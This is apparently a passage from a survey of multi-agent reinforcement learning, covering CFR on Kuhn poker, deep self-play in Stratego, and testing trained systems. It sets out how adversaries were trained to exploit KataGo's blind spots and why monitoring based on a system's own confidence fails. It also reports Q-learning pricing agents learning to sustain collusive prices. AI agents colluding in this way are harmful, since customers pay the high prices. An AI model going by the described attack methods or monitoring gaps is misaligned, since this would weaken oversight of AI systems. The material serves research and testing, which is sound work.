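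For a single agent, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved in exponential time, and nobody has ruled out a polynomial-time method. No polynomial-time method exists for a team, which has been proved without relying on any conjecture, and exact algorithms probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case. For a problem of size n = 10, the exponential 2ⁿ is 1,024, while the doubly exponential 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰⁸.

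The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can fill an n × n grid so that all neighbours are compatible and a given tile sits in the corner. In the team problem, the environment picks two cells at random and shows one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its cell. The team loses 1 if the two answers couldn't belong to the same valid tiling, for example because the cells are neighbours and the tiles are incompatible. To be sure of never losing, the agents must agree in advance on a valid tiling of the whole grid, since neither knows which cell the other will see. A single agent that saw both cells would only need two tiles that fit each other. For n = 1,024, the game lasts about 40 steps, but the agents' plan must cover more than a million cells.

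Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difficulty by counting policies. With two actions, two observations and five steps, one agent has about 2 billion deterministic policies, and a team of two has about 5 × 10¹⁸ combinations. The number of policies doesn't fully explain the difference in difficulty, however. A central controller that saw both agents' observations and chose both actions would have about 10²⁰⁵ policies, yet its problem is in the easier class because it can plan from a belief.

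Bernstein and colleagues prove that with three or more agents, the problem remains NEXP-complete even when the agents' combined observations always determine the state.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The strongest positive result is for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, where no player forgets anything it has seen or done. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and others introduced in 2007, finds an approximate Nash equilibrium of any such game when the rules are known.

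In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, Player 1 always checks at first. If Player 2 then bets, Player 1 folds the jack, calls with the king and calls with the queen a third of the time. After a check, Player 2 bets with the king, checks with the queen and bluffs with the jack a third of the time. If Player 1 did bet, Player 2 would use the same calling rule. Player 2's bluffs make Player 1 indifferent between calling and folding with the queen, because calling wins 2 a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise, an average of −1, and folding also loses 1.

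| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | Player 1's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

The six deals are equally likely, so the value of the game to Player 1 is −1/18, a loss of about 0.056 chips per hand.

CFR works with information sets. An information set contains all the histories that look the same to the player who has to act, such as "I hold the queen, I checked and the other player bet". Both players start with random policies, and each round of CFR has four steps:

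1. For every information set I and action a, compute the counterfactual value v(I, a). This is the sum, over the histories in I, of the player's expected payoff after a times the probability that chance and the opponent's actions lead to that history. The player's own earlier actions don't count towards this probability, so CFR also learns about situations that the player currently avoids.
2. Subtract the average value under the current policy, Σ_a′ π(a′ | I) v(I, a′). The result is the regret for not having played a.
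3. Add this regret to a running total R(I, a).
4. Choose the next policy at I by "regret matching", which gives each action a probability proportional to its total regret if that is positive, and zero otherwise. If no total is positive, choose uniformly.

After the last round, CFR outputs each player's average policy. At each information set, the average weights each round's policy by the probability that the player's own actions under that policy would lead there.

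For example, suppose Player 1 holds the jack in the first round. Against a random opponent, betting loses 0.5 on average and checking loses 1.25. Player 1 holds the jack in a third of deals, so the counterfactual values are −1/6 for betting and −5/12 for checking, and the regret for betting is +1/8. Player 1 therefore always bets with the jack in the second round. But Player 2 has learned to call every bet with a queen or king, so betting with the jack now loses 2 each time. If both players update at the same time, Player 1's probability of betting with the jack is 50%, 100%, 37.5% and 0% in the first four rounds. The current policies can keep swinging like this, and the convergence theorem applies only to their average.

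### From regret to exploitability

Regret matching keeps the total regret at each information set small. It chooses each action with probability proportional to the positive part of that action's total regret, so the next round's regrets, weighted by these positive parts, sum to zero. The cross terms therefore cancel in the sum of the squared positive parts, which grows by at most AΔ² per round, where A is the number of actions and Δ is the range of payoffs. After T rounds, no action's total regret exceeds Δ√(AT).

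These local regrets also limit what a player could have gained by changing its policy everywhere. If player i had used some other policy π′ in every round, its total gain would have been

Σ_I P_i(I) Σ_a π′(a | I) R(I, a)

where P_i(I) is the probability that player i's own choices under π′ lead towards I. No such probability exceeds 1, so with N information sets the gain is at most NΔ√(AT). Divided by T, this gives an average regret of at most NΔ√A/√T, which goes to zero.

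The last part of the argument uses the zero-sum condition. Let u be Player 1's payoff, ū its average over all rounds, and π̄₁ and π̄₂ the average policies. Player 1's average regret is max_π u(π, π̄₂) − ū, and Player 2's is ū − min_π u(π̄₁, π). When the two are added, ū cancels:

max_π u(π, π̄₂) − min_π u(π̄₁, π)

In a two-player zero-sum game, the sum of the players' average regrets equals the total amount they could gain by best-responding to each other's average policy. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) defines exploitability as half of this total, which is the expected winnings of an optimal opponent who plays each side half the time. When both players' average regrets go to zero, so does the exploitability of their average policies.

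In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two actions each, and payoffs range from −2 to 2, so the bound on exploitability after T rounds is 34/√T. This guarantees exploitability of at most 0.01 after about 11.5 million rounds, compared with 0.458 for random play. The bound is loose because each information set involves one particular card, which the player holds in only a third of deals. Accounting for this reduces the number of rounds to about 1.3 million.

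### More players, or less memory

With three or more players, CFR still keeps every player's regret low in a game with perfect recall, so the record of joint play approaches a CCE. But the players' regrets no longer sum to exploitability. Averaging each player's policy separately can also produce policies that are not an equilibrium, as it did for the drivers in Chicken.

Even an exact Nash equilibrium guarantees a player less when there are more than two players. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player that follows its part of any equilibrium is guaranteed at least the value of the game. Suppose instead that several players each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Spacing themselves evenly is an equilibrium, but they can do this in infinitely many ways. If each player picks its spot from a different equilibrium, two of them may end up side by side.

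Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm faced both problems with Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) uses this ring game as an example and justifies Pluribus by its results rather than by an equilibrium guarantee. Pluribus learned a basic strategy through self-play with a sampled version of CFR and improved on it by searching ahead during play. Over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand, with a standard error of 25. This is good evidence that it beat those players, but it doesn't bound how much other opponents could win against it.

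Perfect recall matters because the proof relies on mixing whole policies being equivalent to mixing separately at each information set. Suppose a player chooses left or right twice, forgets its first choice before making the second, and wins if the choices match. "Left, left" and "right, right" both win every time. But if the player uses each in half the training rounds, its average policy chooses left with 50% probability at both decisions and wins only half the time. Poker programs can have this problem because their designers often merge similar situations to save memory, and the merged game may not have perfect recall.

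### Sharing information

Agents that pool some of their information can recover a common belief. The standard construction introduces a coordinator who knows only the information that all the agents share. The coordinator gives each agent a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to every possible value of that agent's private information. This turns the problem into a single-agent POMDP, in which the coordinator's belief covers the hidden state and all the agents' private information. Garrido-Merchán classifies this as an exact reduction when agents share part of their history.

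This approach requires a lot of computation because there are so many prescriptions. Suppose the agents share everything after a one-step delay, so each agent's only private information is its latest observation. With 10 possible observations and two actions, each agent has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 prescriptions, and three agents have about a billion combinations. A longer delay gives each agent more possible private histories, and the number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the number of histories.

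*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) gives a learning algorithm based on such prescriptions that runs in quasi-polynomial time under suitable conditions. But Jordan and Kamgarpour point out that earlier guarantees based on information sharing scale exponentially with the number of players. They add that observability conditions that suffice for one agent don't carry over directly to several, because agents with different observations may form inconsistent beliefs.

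Agents can also exchange beliefs instead of observations. In *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments*, Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed (2025) let each agent average its belief with those of its neighbours in a network once per learning step. They prove that the policies become nearly optimal if the hidden state changes slowly enough for the beliefs to track it. The agents must know beforehand how likely each observation is in each state.

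### Potential games with decoupled dynamics

Jordan and Kamgarpour avoid the need for players to communicate by restricting the problem. In their games, each player has a hidden state that only its own actions affect, and it receives observations of that state alone. The players interact only through their rewards, as when several transmitters share a radio channel. The rewards at each step must also have a potential, as in the potential games of an earlier section.

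Because the players' states evolve separately, one player's observations carry no information about another player's state. The joint belief is therefore the product of the individual beliefs, and each player can track its own state without reasoning about what the others have seen. Poker doesn't fit this model, since a player who holds a card knows that nobody else has it.

The algorithm replaces each player's full history with a window of its last m steps, and the resulting game is close to a potential game. Each player learns a model over its own windows and gradually improves its policy until the players reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. This takes quasi-polynomial time and samples, and neither grows exponentially with the number of players. The theorem also assumes that training covers the possible windows well enough.

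Windows work here because of a strong form of filter stability: each new action and observation must reduce the distance between any two beliefs to at most 1 − ρ times its previous value. With ρ = 0.3, a window of 10 steps leaves less than 3% of the original difference. A player with two actions and two observations has about a million such windows. But the distance must shrink for every possible observation, not just on average, so the sensor in the two-room example doesn't meet this condition when the object stays put.

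### Equilibria between mistaken models

Kara and Yüksel consider agents that run Q-learning on whatever local information they have, without modeling the others. The agents again hold their policies fixed for long phases, so each Q-table approaches the solution of an artificial MDP. Each agent also estimates the value of its current policy. If, in every local state, this value is within a small tolerance of the best value in its Q-table, the agent keeps its policy. Otherwise, it sometimes switches to a random policy from a finite list.

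A subjective Q-learning equilibrium is a joint policy under which every agent is satisfied, meaning that its policy is nearly optimal in its own artificial MDP. That MDP may be a wrong model because it treats the other agents and the unseen parts of the state as independent noise.

The earlier problem with two identical-looking states shows how poor such an equilibrium can be, even with one agent. If the agent plays A 80% of the time, it estimates the value of its policy as −3.6, but its Q-table gives a value of 6 for playing B, so it isn't satisfied. If it plays A and B equally often, all its estimates are 0 and it is satisfied, although remembering its last action would let it earn close to 10.

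The process converges to a subjective equilibrium with high probability if the list contains one and the agents can reach it from any starting point with only unsatisfied agents switching. Such equilibria are known to exist when agents see the global state, and in some symmetric games and games with very many agents. Kara and Yüksel state that the general conditions for existence are an open problem.

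### Measured exploitability of deep methods

CFR updates every information set, which is impossible in large games, and sampled versions can give neural networks very noisy training signals. Many researchers therefore use policy-gradient methods in self-play. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, state that when the policy is a neural network, no general convergence theorem covers PPO (the most common such method), its multi-agent version MAPPO, or their own variant.

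If a game is small enough to compute an exact best response, researchers can measure the exploitability of a finished policy exactly, however it was trained. A low value certifies only that policy in that game, and doesn't guarantee that another training run, or the same run continued for longer, would do as well.

Rudolph and colleagues made such measurements for seven deep learning methods in five games with up to 27 million information sets, including versions of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's moves. Over 7,000 training runs, three general-purpose policy-gradient methods (PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent, or MMD) did best overall. Methods based on CFR, fictitious play and the related double-oracle algorithm did not outperform them, even though the tabular versions of those algorithms provably converge.

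MMD's update shows why policy gradients needn't cycle here. It maximises expected value minus two penalties, one for moving away from a fixed reference policy (often the uniform one) and one for moving far from the current policy. The pull towards the reference damps the cycling, as it did in matching pennies. PPO regularises its updates in similar ways, although designers usually regularise it less in single-agent problems.

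Rudolph and colleagues had predicted this result, and they ask readers to scrutinise how they tuned the competing methods. They also note that four of the five games are similar and that they stopped every run at 10 million steps. *GARIP* (2026) shows how much tuning can matter. Its method pulls each policy towards a running average of past policies, and the paper compares this with MMD and with R-NaD, another regularised method. The figures below are for default settings and add up both players' possible gains. On this scale, random play scores 0.92 in Kuhn poker. Leduc is a six-card poker game.

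| Method | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| GARIP | 0.076 | 0.074 |
| R-NaD | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| MMD | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| CFR, 3,000 rounds | Not reported | 0.116 |

GARIP's lead disappears when each method uses its best settings. CFR had higher exploitability than GARIP in Leduc poker, but this doesn't contradict CFR's theorem, which guarantees that its exploitability approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

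Fan and Farina identify a source of noise specific to this kind of game. PPO evaluates an action partly by what follows it, including later actions that the players sample at random. In a single-agent problem this randomness usually fades as the policy improves, but in a game like matching pennies the players still act randomly at equilibrium. Fan and Farina's method, VRPO, averages over later actions using their known probabilities instead of relying on the sampled actions. In three games with 23 to 52 million information sets, VRPO's exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of tuned baselines, including PPO and MMD.

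*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) starts some training games from positions in existing data, so that agents reach rare situations sooner. This reduces exploitability in games that are hard to explore, but it can bias the equilibrium the agents learn. In Kuhn poker, for example, suppose many training games started just after a bet, with the bettor equally likely to hold the jack or the king. A player with the queen would learn to always call, because the starting positions contain too many bluffs. The paper offers a way to reduce this bias.

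### Stratego and other large games

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which gives more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the number of game states at around 10⁵³⁵. Nobody can compute exact exploitability for a game that large, so the evidence comes from matches.

DeepNash, the system in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), used a neural version of R-NaD to aim for an approximate Nash equilibrium. It ranked third among expert human players on the Gravon platform. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars, and its self-play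 phase used roughly 1/500 of the computation of DeepNash.

Ataraxos starts training with strong regularisation and large policy updates, then reduces both together. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the regularisation too quickly gave rapid early gains but left the policy with too little randomness, which often made the policy easy to exploit. They found the Ataraxos schedule by experiment, and no theorem for neural networks establishes how quickly the regularisation can be reduced without causing this problem.

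The match tested exploitability to some extent. Niemeijer played over three weeks, knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him, and earned a bonus for each win or draw. But he had only 20 games in which to find a weakness, and an optimal opponent might find one that he didn't.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports similar evidence for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights. This resembles the averaging in CFR, but CFR averages action probabilities in a way that its proof requires, and the proof doesn't cover averaging a neural network's weights.

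## What a missing guarantee means for trusting a trained system

No general convergence theorem covers deep networks that learn by self-play, such as the Stratego programs. Whether this is a reason to trust them less depends on what such a theorem would add.

### What a theorem would add

A convergence theorem lets a developer predict, before training starts, where it will end, and the prediction holds for every run. Without a theorem, a good result is evidence only about the run that produced it. Another run may end somewhere else, as happened in Mehta and Meyn's two-state example.

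A convergence guarantee applies to the reward as the designer wrote it. If a designer rewards a warehouse robot for each delivery and forgets to penalise collisions, Q-learning will still converge as guaranteed, but to a dangerous policy that accepts a collision whenever this saves enough time.

The prediction also applies only to the environment that the agent trained in. In the earlier example with states A and B, if B stops giving reward after training, the learned policy of going there is worth 0, while staying in A would be worth 10. The classical theorem also describes the limit of infinitely many updates, but every real run stops after finitely many. A convergence guarantee therefore shows only that training approaches the stated target in that limit, not that the trained system is safe.

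Systems can perform very well without a convergence guarantee. Rawat notes that researchers typically prove convergence after practitioners have shown that an algorithm works, often years later.

Real systems rarely meet the conditions of convergence guarantees, but a developer can still test the finished policy. Testing is a reasonable substitute for a guarantee when the tests resemble the conditions of use. It is much less convincing when someone else can choose those conditions, because a test on typical cases gives little information about the worst case. A proof that a policy is close to equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game does cover the worst case, because it limits how much any opponent can win.

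### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Go is a two-player zero-sum game in which both players see the whole board, and some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium in such games. These proofs don't cover KataGo's training, but one might still hope that so much practice against an ever stronger opponent would remove any easily exploited weakness.

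Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this by freezing KataGo and training an adversary program to beat it. Freezing KataGo made the adversary's problem a single-agent one, as with the fixed opponents discussed earlier. The adversary learned only from its own moves. It couldn't see KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network to predict replies when searching ahead. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

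The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training on 0.13% of the computation used for KataGo. It did so by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. A simple hand-written rule about passing stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the version with the rule, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. This second adversary also beat the original KataGo. The table gives its win rates by how much KataGo searched, measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions examined before each move:

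| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo, at 4,096 visits, is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary loses to amateur Go players. It beats KataGo by steering the game towards positions with a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo evaluates incorrectly. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until just before it loses the group. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

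If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the adversary plays each colour half the time, its 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits, as defined in the previous section, is at least 0.946 out of a possible 1. KataGo did beat strong opponents, but those games tested its play only in the kinds of position that those opponents produce, so they do not limit how much an opponent trained specifically against it could win.

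Programs of similar strength can also differ in how exploitable they are. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) studies agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it, although this comparison used only one training run per agent.

Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to have some weakness because nobody can compute perfect play in Go, but it was less clear that the weakness would be so severe or so hard to repair. KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the updated network at 4,096 visits.

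Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences. They tested later KataGo networks with more training of this kind. They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns to train against each other. Finally, they replaced the type of neural network, in case the old design was to blame. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

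| Defended program | Search per move | Won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| The same program, facing a different kind of attack | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with further attack positions | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 visits | 78% |

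Both the defences and more search made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an account of this work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the 65% in the first row falls to 27% at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources, but the defence didn't carry over to slightly different attacks, even though people could see that the new positions posed much the same problem.

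The missing convergence theorem may not fully explain the weakness in Go. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that only meets an equally strong copy of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake. But the program from the nine-round experiment met many such positions and still failed on small variations. This suggests that the weakness comes at least partly from how neural networks generalise, a problem that could remain if self-play were replaced. Both teams suggest trying methods designed to approach an equilibrium, including those used for poker and Stratego, but they didn't test whether these would remove the weakness.

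### Sellers that learn to charge high prices

The developer of a Go program wants its policy to be close to equilibrium, but an equilibrium between pricing programs may itself be a problem, because customers aren't players in the game.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two sellers of competing products. In each period, each seller chooses one of 15 prices, and a standard demand formula determines their sales. Each seller runs tabular Q-learning with its own profit as the reward and a discount factor of 0.95. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so each table has 225 states and 3,375 entries. The sellers choose at random at first and explore less over time.

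Both sellers see the full state, but this is a general-sum Markov game, and no general theorem covers independent Q-learners in such games. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked for convergence afterwards. They counted a session as converged once neither seller's greedy policy had changed in any state for 100,000 periods, and nearly all sessions met this test. (Even against a fixed rival, the single-agent theorem wouldn't apply. In their main experiment, exploration fades so quickly that each entry gets only about 20 random visits in total.)

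With a unit cost of 1, the Nash equilibrium price for a single period is about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93. Calvano and colleagues found that the sellers' profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the learning and exploration rates. By the demand formula, each seller therefore earned about 36% to 46% more than under competition. Nobody had instructed the sellers to cooperate, and they exchanged no messages.

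To see what sustained these prices, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival typically cut its own price to about 1.54, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The researchers concluded that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts. Economists generally use the word "collusion" only for high prices that sellers sustain in this way.

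A theorem guaranteeing convergence to an equilibrium wouldn't have prevented this outcome. When sellers remember past prices and value future profits, both high and competitive prices can be equilibria of the repeated game, and the theorem wouldn't establish which of them customers would face.

Critics have questioned how far the experiment's results apply to real markets. At the midpoint of the range of learning rates that Calvano and colleagues tried, convergence took 850,000 periods on average, or 97 years for a seller that changes its price once an hour. The usual reply is that a firm can train its program in a simulator first. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) takes this approach in an experiment with human participants, who could use only the policy that Q-learning had reached in simulation. Faster learning may also be possible. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic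 pricing* (2026) describes more advanced algorithms that reach collusive prices much sooner than Q-learning, with each seller's policy a best response to the other's, though only in some runs.

Another objection is that the result depends on how the sellers explore. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites work by Asker and colleagues in which competitive prices return when exploration favours low prices. The same group found that short-sighted learners reach competitive prices if they also update their estimates for prices they didn't charge. On this view, high prices arise because the sellers never properly evaluate the alternatives.

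Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, make the most detailed case that the sellers fail to learn. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and again found high prices, on average 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They also reproduced the response to a price cut, then froze all the policies and ran further tests.

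When a seller was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival usually cut its own price, just as it did after a price cut. Epivent and Lambin had reported this earlier. To see why it happens, one can trace the path of prices from each of the 225 states, since two frozen policies determine the next pair of prices from the current pair. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of policies, every path leads to the same price pair or cycle, so prices would return to it after any disturbance. Their return after a price cut therefore isn't evidence of a rule that specifically punishes cheating.

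If one seller's policy is held fixed, a computer can also find the other's best response exactly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a single price cut followed by a return to the old policy is unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the best policy against a fixed opponent would raise a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and in all but one pair, at least one seller could have gained by changing its policy. The sellers don't make the profitable change because they stopped exploring before they found it.

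This is hard to reconcile with the original finding that about half of the sessions end in a Nash equilibrium along the path of play, with average losses of only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier calculation considered only single price changes from states the sellers actually visit, after which a seller returns to its old policy. A longer plan can be profitable even when no single change is. They also used a different training procedure, and when they retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the average gain fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to show how much of the gap comes from training and how much from the calculation.

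The clearest result came from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who matched sellers from different runs with their policies frozen. Average prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly price. This weakens the reply about simulators, since a policy trained in one firm's simulator may not sustain high prices against a rival's separately trained policy. But this doesn't reliably protect customers. Calvano and colleagues found that rematched sellers that keep learning partly recover their high profits over tens of thousands of periods. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that high prices carried over to new partners when each seller's state included only its own last price.

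The evidence now favours the view that a joint habit, rather than punishment, keeps these sellers' prices high. The distinction matters for competition law and for choosing a remedy, but customers pay the high prices either way. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler pricing methods that cannot make threats can also produce prices above the competitive level. The size of the effect in a real market is less certain. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that prices ended only 23% of the way to the monopoly level when sellers had 200 possible prices instead of 15 and the same amount of training.

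### Language-model agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train large language models, including models that write code or operate software as agents. Yorulmaz and colleagues list language models among the recent applications of multi-agent reinforcement learning.

Such an agent's policy is a large neural network, so the convergence theorems for tabular methods don't apply. The agent sees only part of its environment, such as the files it has opened and the messages it has received, and its agent state is limited to the text the model can process at once. It may also work alongside copies of itself. If the copies learn together and share their weights, every update changes each agent and all its partners at the same time. If the developer freezes the weights before deployment, the copies become a fixed part of one another's environment, but each copy still can't see everything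 the others have seen.

No theorem in the earlier sections covers this combination, and the nearest ones require conditions that these agents don't meet. For example, Jordan and Kamgarpour's result for several agents with hidden states requires that no agent's actions affect another agent's state. That condition fails when two agents edit the same file.

A developer who has no proof of where training ends must decide whether to release the agent based on tests beforehand and monitoring afterwards. But the missing proof doesn't necessarily explain a particular failure. Even with a convergence guarantee, an agent may do harm because training converged as intended on a badly written reward, or because its task differs from those it trained on.

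### Evidence that can stand in for a theorem

Knowing which step of a proof fails can help a developer choose what to test. If the agent learned alongside other learners, its policy may work only with them. If the agent uses a neural network, it is more likely to fail in situations that were rare in its training data.

A convergence theorem covers every training run. Without one, developers can estimate how often training ends well by repeating it with different random seeds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, which is enough to show how widely the outcomes vary. Ten runs show much less, because even if one run in five ends badly, all ten will end well about 11% of the time. Repetition also can't reveal a fault that all the runs share. Thousands of successful training runs for Go programs might all have produced the same blind spot, and a developer who compared only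 their playing strength wouldn't have noticed it.

An **exploitability test** is a direct search for the worst case. In a game as large as Go, testers have to train an adversary, and if it rarely wins, the reason may just be that the adversary is weak. Tseng and colleagues trained adversaries against the program from the nine-round experiment. One won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another won 42% at 65,536 visits, so testing only the first could have made the program look safe with enough search.

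**Held-out partners**, which the agent never met in training, show whether its behaviour depends on particular partners. For example, high prices collapsed between strangers, which testing within the original pairs could not have revealed. But the results depend on who the new partners are. Partners from the same training method may share the agent's habits, and ordinary partners don't search for its weaknesses. KataGo did very well against opponents it had never trained with until someone built one to find its weaknesses.

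Testing a policy in changed environments can show whether it depends on details of its training, but random changes can make it look more robust than it is. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) removes some of the actions available to self-play agents, including tabular Q-learners, in poker and other games. In versions of Leduc poker, an adversary that chose which actions to remove had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Automated searches can find harmful changes that a tester wouldn't think of, but they cover only the kinds of change that their designers allow. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for situations where a given multi-agent policy fails, without having to train an opponent.

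Monitoring after deployment covers the real environment, including changes that nobody anticipated, but it can detect a failure only after it has begun. A long record without problems may just mean that nobody has tried the right attack. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the weaknesses they found. Monitoring that relies on the system's own confidence would have failed too, since KataGo predicted an almost certain win in games it was about to lose. Monitoring also can't show how a system would respond to events that haven't happened. For example, a regulator could see from market data that prices are high, but not what the sellers' programs would do if a rival cut its price or a new seller entered. To find out, the regulator would need access to the programs so that it could freeze them and test their responses.
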